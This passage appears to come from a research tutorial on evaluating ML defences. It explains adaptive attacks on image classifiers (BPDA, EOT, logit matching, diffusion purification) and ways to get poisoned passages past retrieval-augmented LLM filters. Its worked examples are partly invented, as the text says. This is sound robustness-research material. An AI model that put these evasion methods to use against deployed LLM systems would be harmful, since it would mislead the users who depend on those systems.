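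Success in retrieval poisoning is mostly well defined for short factual questions. It is much less clear for attacks that bias product recommendations, which Zou and colleagues also mention, because the system might list the attacker's brand second or recommend it with reservations. Even for factual questions, a reply can contain the target answer without endorsing it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that the choice of success measure can substantially change the verdict on a defence, so developers should choose the measure before the test.

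### Kerckhoffs' principle and acceptable secrets

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the attacker knows how the defence works, and the defender may keep only a small secret, like the key in cryptography. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* requires that the defender can easily replace this secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

Random choices that the defence makes afresh for every input meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the defence always adds to the classifier's output does not meet both, because an attacker who can predict the normal output for some image can subtract it from the observed output to recover the secret vector.

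A cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places also fails the second condition. The sender can change that number at any time, but an eavesdropper needs to try only 25 shifts. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses this cipher to mock a common kind of defence paper. Changing the shift from 13 to 14 defeats an attacker who always shifts back by 13, but the new cipher is no more secure than the old one.

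MELON, a defence for language models, relies on a weak secret, which is the request it substitutes for the user's when it runs the model again. That request is part of the published method, and Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded more often when it used full knowledge of the method. A filter's cut-off score is also a weak secret if the attacker can see which passages the filter removes, because they can then find the cut-off by trial and error.

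Retrieval researchers often apply the principle to only part of the system. Zou and colleagues invoke it to justify giving the attacker the retriever's parameters, as does *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). This is reasonable, because many systems use public retrievers. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for instance, uses one by default. But the principle covers the defence as well. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also gives the attacker these parameters, to show robustness against "even the most advanced attacks", but an advanced attacker would know the defence's design too.

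### Four levels of adaptation

Attackers can adapt to a defence to different degrees. The examples in the table use a filter that removes retrieved passages if they are too similar to one another.

| Level | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaware of the defence | Uses an attack that nobody designed with the defence in mind | Inserts PoisonedRAG's passages unchanged |
| 2. Designed against its family | Targets a weakness that similar defences share | Varies the style of the passages, as Chen and colleagues do |
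| 3. Aware of its exact design | Studies this defence and targets its particular steps | Writes passages that score just below the filter's cut-off |
| 4. Optimised with feedback from it | Tries candidates on the defended system and revises them | Sees which passages the filter removes and rewrites those |

At level 1 the attacker uses a fixed attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* sees no justification for studying this attacker as a threat model. Carlini and Wagner had included one in their detector tests, solely to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit and asked others not to cite their paper in support of such tests. *DenialRAG* (2026), which proposes an attack, does not assume that the attacker knows which of five defences the system uses. That is a fair way to show that an attack works widely, but a weak test of any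 of the five defences.

A paper can truthfully call its attack "adaptive" at level 2, 3 or 4. Chen and colleagues designed their attack with similarity-based defences in mind, but they finished the passages before the tests and used no feedback from any defence, so it is level 2. Tramèr and colleagues went further in attacking thirteen image defences. For each defence, they read the paper to find possible weaknesses, tested for them experimentally and then built an attack specific to that defence. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters for prompt injection, their search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which is level 4.

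The attacker's level of knowledge can make a large difference. Full knowledge of MELON, for example, raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%. The search without that knowledge doesn't fit neatly into the four levels, because the attacker had feedback without knowing the defence's design. A paper should therefore state what its attacker knew about the defence and what feedback they received, rather than just calling the attack adaptive.

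*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, rates adaptive testing as a low concern for 51% of its 47 entries on defences against poisoning, prompt injection and related threats. This suggests that many researchers attempt adaptive tests, but the percentage alone does not show which level the tests reached.

### The dispute over the attacker's budget

Limits such as ε and B determine which inputs count as valid attacks. Researchers broadly accept that a threat model needs these limits, but they disagree about whether it should also limit how much computation the attacker can use to find a valid input.

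Carlini wrote in 2018 that no reasonable threat model would let an attacker take 10 or 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which he co-wrote the following year, softened this to "few reasonable threat models" but still asked testers to imagine an attacker who will spend as long as necessary. Nasr and colleagues also hold that nobody should artificially restrict the attacker's computation. They ask whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. They accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

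Choudhary and colleagues built attacks against their own defence, AV Filter, which removes passages that draw an unusual share of the model's attention. The attacks succeeded in up to 35% of cases. They generally took around a thousand times as long as an ordinary poisoning attack, and in the slowest setting they took 18,617 seconds per question, or about five hours on one high-end GPU. Choudhary and colleagues call them "an extreme limit rather than a practical threat" because they take so long and because the attacker needs access to the model's internals and the exact clean passages.

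The objection about access is weak, because their own threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the system's architecture and the collection. The objection about cost is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the target. If the GPU costs $3 an hour, the slowest attack costs about $16 per question, which is cheap for someone who wants to plant a single false report that a company is going bankrupt. Attacking 10,000 questions would cost about $155,000, which would deter many attackers.

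The two positions support different conclusions. If an attack succeeds within the threat model but takes many resources, Nasr and colleagues can conclude that the defence is not robust, but not that real attackers will use the attack. Choudhary and colleagues can report the resources used by the best attack they found, but that is only an upper bound on the minimum needed, because somebody may find an attack that needs fewer.

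In a threat model, a limit on the attacker's queries is easier to justify than a limit on computation, because the operator of a deployed system can restrict how many queries each user makes but can't control computation on the attacker's own machines. Limiting queries to the deployed system does little, however, if the attacker can run a copy of it.

### Reporting success as a curve

If a paper reports the ASR at many budgets, readers can judge how large a budget an attacker needs. A curve of ASR against budget shows, at each value b, the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds using at most b. The budget may be ε, B, the number of attempts or the computing time, and the paper should vary one of these limits while holding the others constant.

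For images, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel x:

d(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y.

The true robust accuracy at limit ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change can estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε in one run. For each value of ε, the tester counts the images for which the change found is larger than ε. An attack that maximises the loss within one limit needs a separate run for each limit, or a binary search on each image. With either method, the measured curve is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

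For a search that tries one candidate after another, the tester can plot ASR against the number of attempts by recording only the attempt at which each case first succeeds. In Nasr and colleagues' search, for example, MetaSecAlign's training hardly changed the final ASR, but a typical success took 37 attempts instead of 14. If they had stopped at 20 attempts, the training would probably have looked much more effective. The curve would show both the delay and the defence's eventual failure. It also helps reveal a faulty attack, since ASR should not fall as the budget grows.

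### Two example claims

The defences and figures in these two claims are invented. The image defence combines adversarial training with random resizing:

> On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier keeps at least 45% robust accuracy against any change with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The attacker wants any wrong label. They know the full design, the weights and the range of random sizes, but not the size that will be drawn for a given input. They can compute gradients through the whole system, with no limit on queries or computation. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the altered image in more than half of 100 fresh random draws. Our attack used up to 10,000 steps per image, and we report robust accuracy for every perturbation limit from 0 to 16/255.

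The retrieval defence splits the retrieved passages into random groups, filters each group and combines the answers:

> For 500 listed factual questions on the NQ collection, the attacker succeeds on at most 15% when the system retrieves K = 10 passages. For each question, at least two clean passages among the top ten give the correct answer. The attacker chooses a false answer and inserts up to B = 3 passages of at most 200 words per question, but cannot change existing passages or the question. They know the question's exact wording, the correct answer, the whole collection and the defence's design, including its cut-off scores. They can run their own copy of the whole system and see which passages the filter removes. The only thing they don't know is the grouping, which the system draws again for each question. An attack succeeds if the reply endorses the false answer. The claim covers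 attackers who try up to 1,000 sets of passages per question, and we report the attack success rate (ASR) after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries.

An attack that leaves 40% of the images correctly labelled refutes the image claim, even if it takes a month to run. The retrieval claim is weaker, because an attack that succeeds for half the questions after 5,000 tries would not refute it. An attacker with their own copy of the system could easily make that many tries, so an operator who expects determined attackers should ask for a test that allows more.

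## Adapting an attack to an image classifier's defence

Tramèr and colleagues wrote up their attacks on thirteen image defences as a tutorial on adapting an attack to a defence. Earlier papers had typically shown only the final, successful attack, so readers could not tell how researchers had found it. The tutorial also includes the first guesses and failed attempts.

### The procedure

Tramèr and colleagues followed roughly the same steps for each defence:

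1. Read the paper, looking for reasons why the developers' attacks might have failed even though adversarial examples exist.
2. Read the code, which may differ from the description in the paper.
3. Form hypotheses, for example that the original attack ignored the defence's random noise, and test them with small experiments.
4. Choose a loss function that rises as the attack gets closer to succeeding.
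5. Choose an optimiser, which is the method of searching for an image with a high loss.
6. Run the attack, study why it fails where it does, and revise the hypotheses, the loss or the optimiser.

Reading the code was especially useful for "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", a detector that rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. The developers had reported that a standard gradient attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and over 32% with another common loss. These two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the attack.

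In the code, the attack moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas the standard method moves every pixel by the same amount. When a classifier is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is unsure, so the attack hardly changed the image. The detector used the same non-standard code to count steps, and would probably have worked better with the standard version.

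### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in many small steps of size α:

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y))).

The attack starts at a random point within ε of the original image x. At each step, it moves every pixel value up or down by α, using the sign of the gradient to increase the loss, despite the name "projected gradient descent". Proj then moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. If ε is 8 and α is 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that starts at its original value of 120 and always moves up reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the attacker scales the whole gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs.

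The Carlini–Wagner attack maximises L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖, where λ sets the penalty for changing the image. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, and runs a binary search over λ to find the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Both attacks need a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can spoil it. The defence may include an operation whose derivative is missing or misleading, make random choices, or use such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

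### A stand-in for steps without a useful derivative

Many defences clean up the image x with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, so the defended classifier is f(g(x)). If g rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, for example, tiny changes to the image almost never change the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to obtain the loss, and a backward pass, which goes back through the same operations to find how each pixel affects the loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real g on the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function on the backward pass. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns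 its input unchanged. With this replacement, the attacker computes the gradient of f at the cleaned image g(x) and uses it to update x.

In the rounding example, a pixel value of 0.52 becomes 0.5. If raising the rounded value slightly above 0.5 would increase the undefended classifier's loss, the attacker raises the original value. The first few steps have no effect on the defended classifier, but once the original value passes 0.55, it rounds to 0.6 and the loss changes.

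The attacker should use the stand-in only on the backward pass. Using it on both passes would attack a different classifier, one without the defence's real cleaning step. When the researchers tried this, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because its gradients are approximate.

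BPDA does not suit every defence. If g runs a long optimisation, the attacker can instead search only among images that g leaves unchanged. They write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and adjust z, so the gradient no longer has to pass through g.

### Averaging over a defence's random choices

If a defence makes random choices r, the gradient changes each time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages it over n separate draws at each step of the attack:

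∇E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇L(f_{r_i}(x), y).

Suppose that for one pixel the gradient is +5 in half the draws and −3 in the other half. An attack that uses the sign of a single draw at each step moves the pixel up as often as down, so on average the pixel doesn't move. The average gradient is +1, so an attack that averages enough draws at each step moves the pixel steadily up.

Attacking ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, requires both techniques. ME-Net randomly discards many of an image's pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the reconstruction. Its developers had attacked it using BPDA with many random restarts, but had not averaged the gradient within each step. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the developers' CIFAR-10 results of 35% robust accuracy with normal training and 50% with adversarial training. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random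 draws per step, and robust accuracy fell to 15% and 32% respectively.

Averaging the results of separate failed attacks is much less effective than attacking the whole defence at once. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's outputs over the blends. Its developers ran several separate attacks on an image and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, which left about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole blending process at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same classifier had 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defence, so blending added almost no robustness.

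### What the thirteen attacks had in common

The most general advice Tramèr and colleagues draw from their attacks is to keep the attack simple. They started as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added parts only when that failed. A simple attack is easier to debug, and all of theirs were simpler than the adaptive attacks the defences' developers had tried.

Tramèr and colleagues also advise attacking the whole defence where possible, including any cleaning step. One defence compresses an image with a Fourier-type transform before classifying it, to protect against attacks that change only a few pixels. Its developers tested it by making adversarial examples for the undefended classifier and then compressing them. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran an existing attack on the compression and classifier together. It succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels,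 compared with about 15 when there is no defence.

An attack on a complicated defence can succeed by targeting only the part that matters most. The generative classifier among the thirteen scores each possible label by adding four terms, three of which varied little between labels. Attacking the remaining term alone cut accuracy below 5%. Another defence passed its outputs through a numerically unstable combination of exponentials and logarithms, which spoiled the gradients. Removing those operations from the attacked copy and switching to another loss cut accuracy from a reported 57% to under 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong label brought it below 5%.

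Changing the objective can also make the search easier. One defence gives each label a fixed target point and assigns an image to the label whose point is nearest to the image's features (the numbers the network computes from it). An attack with cross-entropy as its objective reduced accuracy to 24%, or 18% after rescaling. Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the features towards each wrong label's point in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

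The optimiser and its settings matter even when the loss is right. For a defence that trains several varied models and combines their predictions, the developers had run PGD for only 10 steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same limit on pixel changes and improved the search in stages:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
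| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

A different attack starts from an image far from the original that the classifier already mislabels, then moves towards the original along the edge of the mislabelled region. It can therefore succeed where PGD, which starts near the original, gets stuck.

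An attacker without access to gradients can also adapt its search to the defence. The AAA-sine defence alters a classifier's reported scores, which interferes with attacks that rely on them. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that when the attacker alternated between lowering and raising the reported loss, instead of always lowering it, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

Finally, Tramèr and colleagues warn developers who combine a defence with adversarial training that if the defence weakens the attack used in training, the classifier learns from poor examples. For example, ME-Net was trained on attacks that used BPDA without averaging over the random draws. It reached 32%, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network more than 40%.

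### Losses that reward failed attacks

Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. An inconsistent loss may be easy to raise, but even an image that maximises it may not fool the defence.

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, another of the thirteen defences, has a separate detector for each label. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks the label, and the defence rejects the image if that label's detector gives it a low score. To pass off a picture of a dog as a cat, an attacker must fool the classifier and also get a high score from the cat detector. But once the developers' attack had fooled the classifier, its loss rewarded a high score from any detector except the dog's. The attack could raise the truck detector's score, for example, even though the defence checks only the cat detector when the image is labelled as a cat.

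In the other version, the classifier picks the label whose detector gives the highest score. The developers again maximised the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose an image of a dog scores 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for truck. Raising all three scores by 10 raises the highest wrong score from 3 to 13, but the label is still dog.

Tramèr and colleagues fixed both problems by targeting one wrong label at a time. Their attack first made the defence pick that label, then raised the score of that label's detector. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result for each image. With detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second.

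The same mistake can affect a standard package of attacks. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retested a defence that gives each real label an extra "dummy" label. During training, the classifier learns to put adversarial examples of a dog into the dummy-dog class. In use, the defence converts dummy-dog back to dog, so the final answer is still correct.

Writing z_i for the classifier's score for label i, a usual attack tries to achieve

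z_y − max z_i < 0, over all i other than y.

It can meet this condition by raising the score for dummy-dog, which the defence then converts to the correct label. An attack that fools this defence has to make some other label beat both dog and dummy-dog:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max z_i < 0, over all i other than y and y + K.

Yu and colleagues built a loss that lowers both scores and puts more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the defence kept 58.61% accuracy against 4,900 steps of AutoAttack, the standard package. Their attack reduced this to 32.01% in 100 steps and 29.52% in 1,000. It passed AutoAttack's final result after three steps, so AutoAttack's weaker result was not due to too few steps. The 29.52% is below the 40% or more that Tramèr and colleagues report for ordinary adversarial training on the same type of network. The two figures come from different training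 runs, but they suggest that the dummy labels may have made the classifier worse.

An attack that has to fool both a classifier and a detector often adds a weighted penalty to the loss for being detected. The weight can change the result considerably. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence with a detector for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and tests it with the loss

cross-entropy − β · max(p − τ, 0),

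where p is the detector's response and τ is the threshold at which it reacts. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 39.6% with β = 0, 27.2% with β = 0.1 and 34.7% with β = 1. With β = 0, the attack ignores the detector. With β = 1, it seems to spend too much of its effort on avoiding detection, because even without the defence robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 2.6%. The result to report is the lowest, 27.2%, and an intermediate weight might lower it further.

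An attack can succeed even if its loss is inconsistent. A defence called EMPIR takes a majority vote of three models, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the models' probabilities. This loss is inconsistent because the average can favour a wrong label that doesn't win the vote. For example, if the three models give a wrong label probabilities of 100%, 40% and 40%, the average is 60%, but two of the models may still vote for the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but tried the simple loss first, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better one.

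### Case 1: k-Winners-Take-All

A k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its developers chose this rule because it makes gradients useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version that keeps a tenth of the values in each layer.

For example, a layer with k = 2 and the values 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 passes on 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0 instead. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this switch, because the third output is zero there and stays at zero under smaller changes. A real network has many such switches in every layer.

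Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the developers had used. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the classifier's output along a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1%. Even within this range, the output stayed roughly level for a short distance, jumped, and levelled off again. A gradient describes the slope of one level stretch but not the jumps, and the attack has to cross many jumps to reach the perturbation limit ε.

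The attacker needs the overall trend across many jumps. If the loss rises like a staircase, by 1 whenever a pixel value increases by 0.001, the gradient is zero on every step. But the loss is about 60 higher when the pixel value is 0.03 above its starting point than when it is 0.03 below.

To find this trend, Tramèr and colleagues sampled the area around the image with M = 20,000 random perturbations δ, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ equals ε = 8/255. They give the estimate as

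g(x) = (2/σM) · Σ [∇L(f(x + δ), y) + ∇L(f(x − δ), y)],

summed over M/2 pairs. The averaging cancels out much of the random variation between neighbouring stretches, so the result describes the wider area. The constant in front does not affect an attack that uses only the sign.

The formula averages gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues' discussion describes a black-box attack that estimates the slope from differences in the loss. On a perfectly flat staircase, this distinction is crucial, because averaging zero gradients still gives zero. A difference-based version would weight each perturbation by the change in loss:

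g(x) ≈ (1/σ²M) · Σ δ · [L(f(x + δ), y) − L(f(x − δ), y)].

This estimate includes the jumps. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the released code to see which version produced the results.

The attack, run for 100 steps, reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the normally trained network, and from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives this type of network more than 40%, so k-WTA removed nearly all of the benefit. The likely reason is that the attack used in training relied on the same misleading gradients, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples.

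The search tries 20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps, so it evaluates the network about two million times per image. The developers had argued that the strongest black-box test was to transfer adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network. That takes far less computation, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because separately trained networks can differ greatly internally.

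### Case 2: "The Odds are Odd"

"The Odds are Odd" is a detector based on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. It uses the classifier's logits, which are its raw scores for each label before it converts them to probabilities. Let c be the label that the classifier picks for an image x, and z(x)_i the logit for another label i. The detector computes

E_δ[(z(x + δ)_i − z(x + δ)_c) − (z(x)_i − z(x)_c)],

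where δ is random noise and E_δ is the average over many draws. It rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any label i.

Tramèr and colleagues split this expression into two terms:

- s₁ = E_δ[z(x + δ)_i − z(x + δ)_c], which is how far label i is ahead of c after noise
- s₂ = z(x)_c − z(x)_i, which is how far c is ahead of i without noise.

For an ordinary image, c still leads after noise is added, so s₁ is negative and nearly cancels s₂. The sum s₁ + s₂ is therefore the part of c's lead that noise removes. The invented figures below show how different attacks affect this sum, with a rejection threshold of 3.

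| Image | s₁ | s₂ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | −7 | 8 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | −18 | 30 | 12 | Rejected |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | Rejected |
| PGD averaged over noise | −32 | 40 | 8 | Rejected |
| Logit matching | −6 | 8 | 2 | Accepted |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it makes the classifier far more confident than it would be on an ordinary image, which makes s₂ too large. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the point where the label changes, so noise easily pushes the image back and s₁ is too large. The developers had also combined PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more stable under noise, but s₂ is still too large. The combined attack succeeded more often, but its success rate remained low.

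An adversarial example that passes has to resist noise about as well as an ordinary image does, with about the same confidence. Tramèr and colleagues therefore copied the logits of an ordinary image. For each wrong label t, they chose an unaltered image x_t with that label and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

If the logits match, the classifier outputs t with ordinary confidence, and s₂ is normal. An image classified with ordinary confidence also tends to resist noise, because both properties depend on how far the image is from the point where the label would change.

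The developers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Logit matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Using ten sources does worse because each extra test can also reject ordinary images, so every threshold must be more lenient to keep the false-alarm rate the same.

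Tramèr and colleagues then added EOT, so that the logits also matched on average after noise. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary images. Other researchers independently published a very similar attack. The developers had gained little from EOT because they had used it with the wrong loss.

The classifier in this test was trained in the ordinary way. Matching another image's logits is known to be difficult on an adversarially trained classifier, so this attack would probably fail if the detector were combined with one. Tramèr and colleagues leave that combination as an exercise for the reader.

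### A recent case: purification with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, then removes it in many small steps using a network trained to generate pictures. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. An attack on the whole defence has to compute gradients back through every step, which takes so much memory that some researchers used approximations. Others stored only the intermediate images and recomputed the rest during the backward pass.

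*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in all the earlier implementations of this recomputation. Some used slightly different time steps on the two passes because of rounding. Some averaged over too few random draws, because standard attack software processed them one at a time. Others left out part of the gradient in defences that use the original image to guide the purification.

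To measure the effect of the gradients alone, Kassis and colleagues reran earlier tests with the same scoring method. For DiffPure, a widely studied purification defence, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.11% to 48.05%, although their attack took 10 steps and earlier ones took up to 100. For GDMP, a guided version, it fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. They used 256 test images, so the five-point fall for GDMP could be partly due to chance, but the fall for DiffPure is too large to be explained by chance.

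Besides the problem with gradients, most earlier tests purified the final altered image only once, although another random draw might have led to a different label. Kassis and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful if the classifier mislabels any of ten purified versions of the image. The table shows the results for two attacks designed to defeat purification, in their original implementations and with corrected gradients.

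| Defence | Attack | Original gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.7% | 10.2% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.7% | 3.9% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.5% | 7.8% |

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random draws misdirects the search. Their attack, also called DiffHammer, instead concentrates on the draws that look most vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues argue that a standard attack with correct gradients does not need such additions.

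Under a majority vote over ten purified versions of each image, DiffPure kept 39.5% accuracy against the standard attack and 38.3% against DiffHammer, a difference of three images out of 256. GDMP kept 16.8% against the standard attack and 25.4% against DiffHammer, so the simpler, standard attack was clearly better. But when one mislabelled version out of ten was enough for the attack to succeed, DiffHammer did better against DiffPure, leaving 10.2% accuracy compared with 17.2% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but this gap of 18 images is larger than chance would usually produce. DiffHammer's additions may therefore still help an attacker who needs only one success in several tries.

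The majority-vote results also show the limits of BPDA. DiffPure appeared to keep 72.3% accuracy when the attack replaced purification with the identity function on the backward pass, but it kept only 39.5% when the attack used the full gradient. An approximation that works for a simple cleaning step can be too crude for one that runs a network many times.

Faulty gradients had the largest effect on MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. An attacker's changes can affect the result only through this guidance. Standard software leaves out the second-order derivatives needed to differentiate through it, so the original tests had no meaningful gradient. Robust accuracy in those tests was 92.67%. With the gradient restored and averaged over 128 draws, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote, and 2.73% if a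 single mislabelled version counted as a success for the attack. They also changed the scoring, but a majority vote generally favours the defence, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the fall to 25.78%.

Purification still gives some protection within the usual limit on pixel changes, as DiffPure's 39.5% shows. Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% with another attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. They limited how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure, not how much each pixel changes, so their result reveals a serious weakness but does not refute a claim about changes within ε.

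*TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer form of purification, reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under the same smooth attack and considerably better results for its own method. The developers ran this test themselves, on 64 images because each attack takes so much computation. The attack came from work on earlier purification defences, so the new method still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

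## Adapting a poisoning attack to a retrieval defence

Defences against retrieval poisoning protect different steps of the system and detect different signs of poison. To adapt an attack, the attacker first needs to find the step where the attack fails and the sign the defence detects.

### Three rates that multiply

A poisoning attack succeeds if the retriever fetches at least one poisoned passage (R), at least one of these survives the defence (S), and the model then gives the target answer (G). The ASR is the product of three rates:

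ASR = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(G | R, S).

P(S | R) is the survival rate among cases in which the retriever fetched some poison, and P(G | R, S) is the rate of target answers among cases in which some poison also survived. For defences that use a vote instead of deleting passages, a passage survives if its answer gets through the vote. The formula leaves out cases where the model gives the target answer by its own mistake. A tester can count these by running the system without poison.

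The invented figures below show why an adaptation can be worthwhile even if it makes the attack worse at two of the three steps.

| Attack | Retrieved | Survives if retrieved | Target answer if it survives | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 10% | 90% | 8.6% |
| Adapted | 85% | 70% | 80% | 47.6% |

The adapted passages rank a little lower and mislead the model a little less often, but they get past the filter seven times as often. A tester who checked only the retrieval rate, or only the success rate without the defence, would wrongly discard them.

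Testers have to measure each later step's success rate only on the cases that reach that step. Suppose half of an attacker's passages are blunt and half are mild. The blunt ones persuade the model 90% of the time but never survive the filter, while the mild ones persuade it 40% of the time and always survive. Measured separately on all the passages, the survival rate is 50% and the persuasion rate is 65%, which multiply to 32.5%. The true ASR is 20%, because only the mild half survives and those passages persuade the model 40% of the time.

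Some tests skip the retrieval step by placing the poisoned passage directly among the retrieved ones, which sets P(R) to 100%. This is reasonable for studying a filter, but the resulting ASR applies only to cases where retrieval succeeds. If the retriever would fetch the adapted passage half the time, a reported ASR of 30% corresponds to 15% for the complete attack.

### The sign each defence relies on

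| Sign of poison | Defences | What an adaptive test must vary | Likely cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Perplexity filters, RAGuard | How natural each part of the passage reads | Lower rank, if natural wording matches the question less closely |
| Unusual match with the question | RAGuard, RAGPart, RAGMask | How closely the passage matches, and through which words | Lower rank |
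| Resemblance between poisoned passages | TrustRAG | Style and content across passages, or their number | Some versions persuade less, and one passage alone has less weight |
| Being outnumbered | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG | Number and rank of passages, and how openly they contradict clean ones | More passages, or a weaker false claim |
| Concentrated influence on the answer | AV Filter | How much of the model's attention the passage draws | A weaker pull towards the target answer, and a long search |
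| Open support for the false answer | RAGForensics | Whether any one passage supports that answer by itself | More passages, all of which must be retrieved |

An attack that rewords its passages but keeps the sign a defence relies on to detect them barely tests that defence. The developers of several of these defences have published their own adaptive tests, which differ mainly in how directly they target that sign.

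### Unusual wording and suspicious matches

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so garbled text scores high. Choudhary and colleagues tried a filter that removes the retrieved passage with the highest perplexity. The filter failed to lower PoisonedRAG's attack success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. PoisonedRAG uses a language model to write its false claims, so they read fluently, and the filter presumably removed clean passages instead.

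RAGuard, the filter proposed in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (a different system has the same name), splits each passage into two parts and scores them separately. It samples 1,000 passages from the collection to learn what is normal, then removes a retrieved passage if any of these holds:

- The difference in perplexity between the two parts is in the most extreme 2.5% at either end.
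- The higher of the two perplexities is in the top 2.5%.
- The passage's similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%.

RAGuard also retrieves 15 passages instead of 5, so that enough remain after filtering. On NQ, it caught 96.2% of PoisonedRAG's passages and wrongly removed 2.8% of the clean ones.

The paper focuses on white-box attackers, who may be easier for RAGuard to catch. White-box PoisonedRAG opens the passage with the question but swaps some of its words, which can leave odd wording next to a fluent false claim. The black-box version leaves the question unchanged and succeeds about as often when there is no defence, so a tester should run both versions before building anything new.

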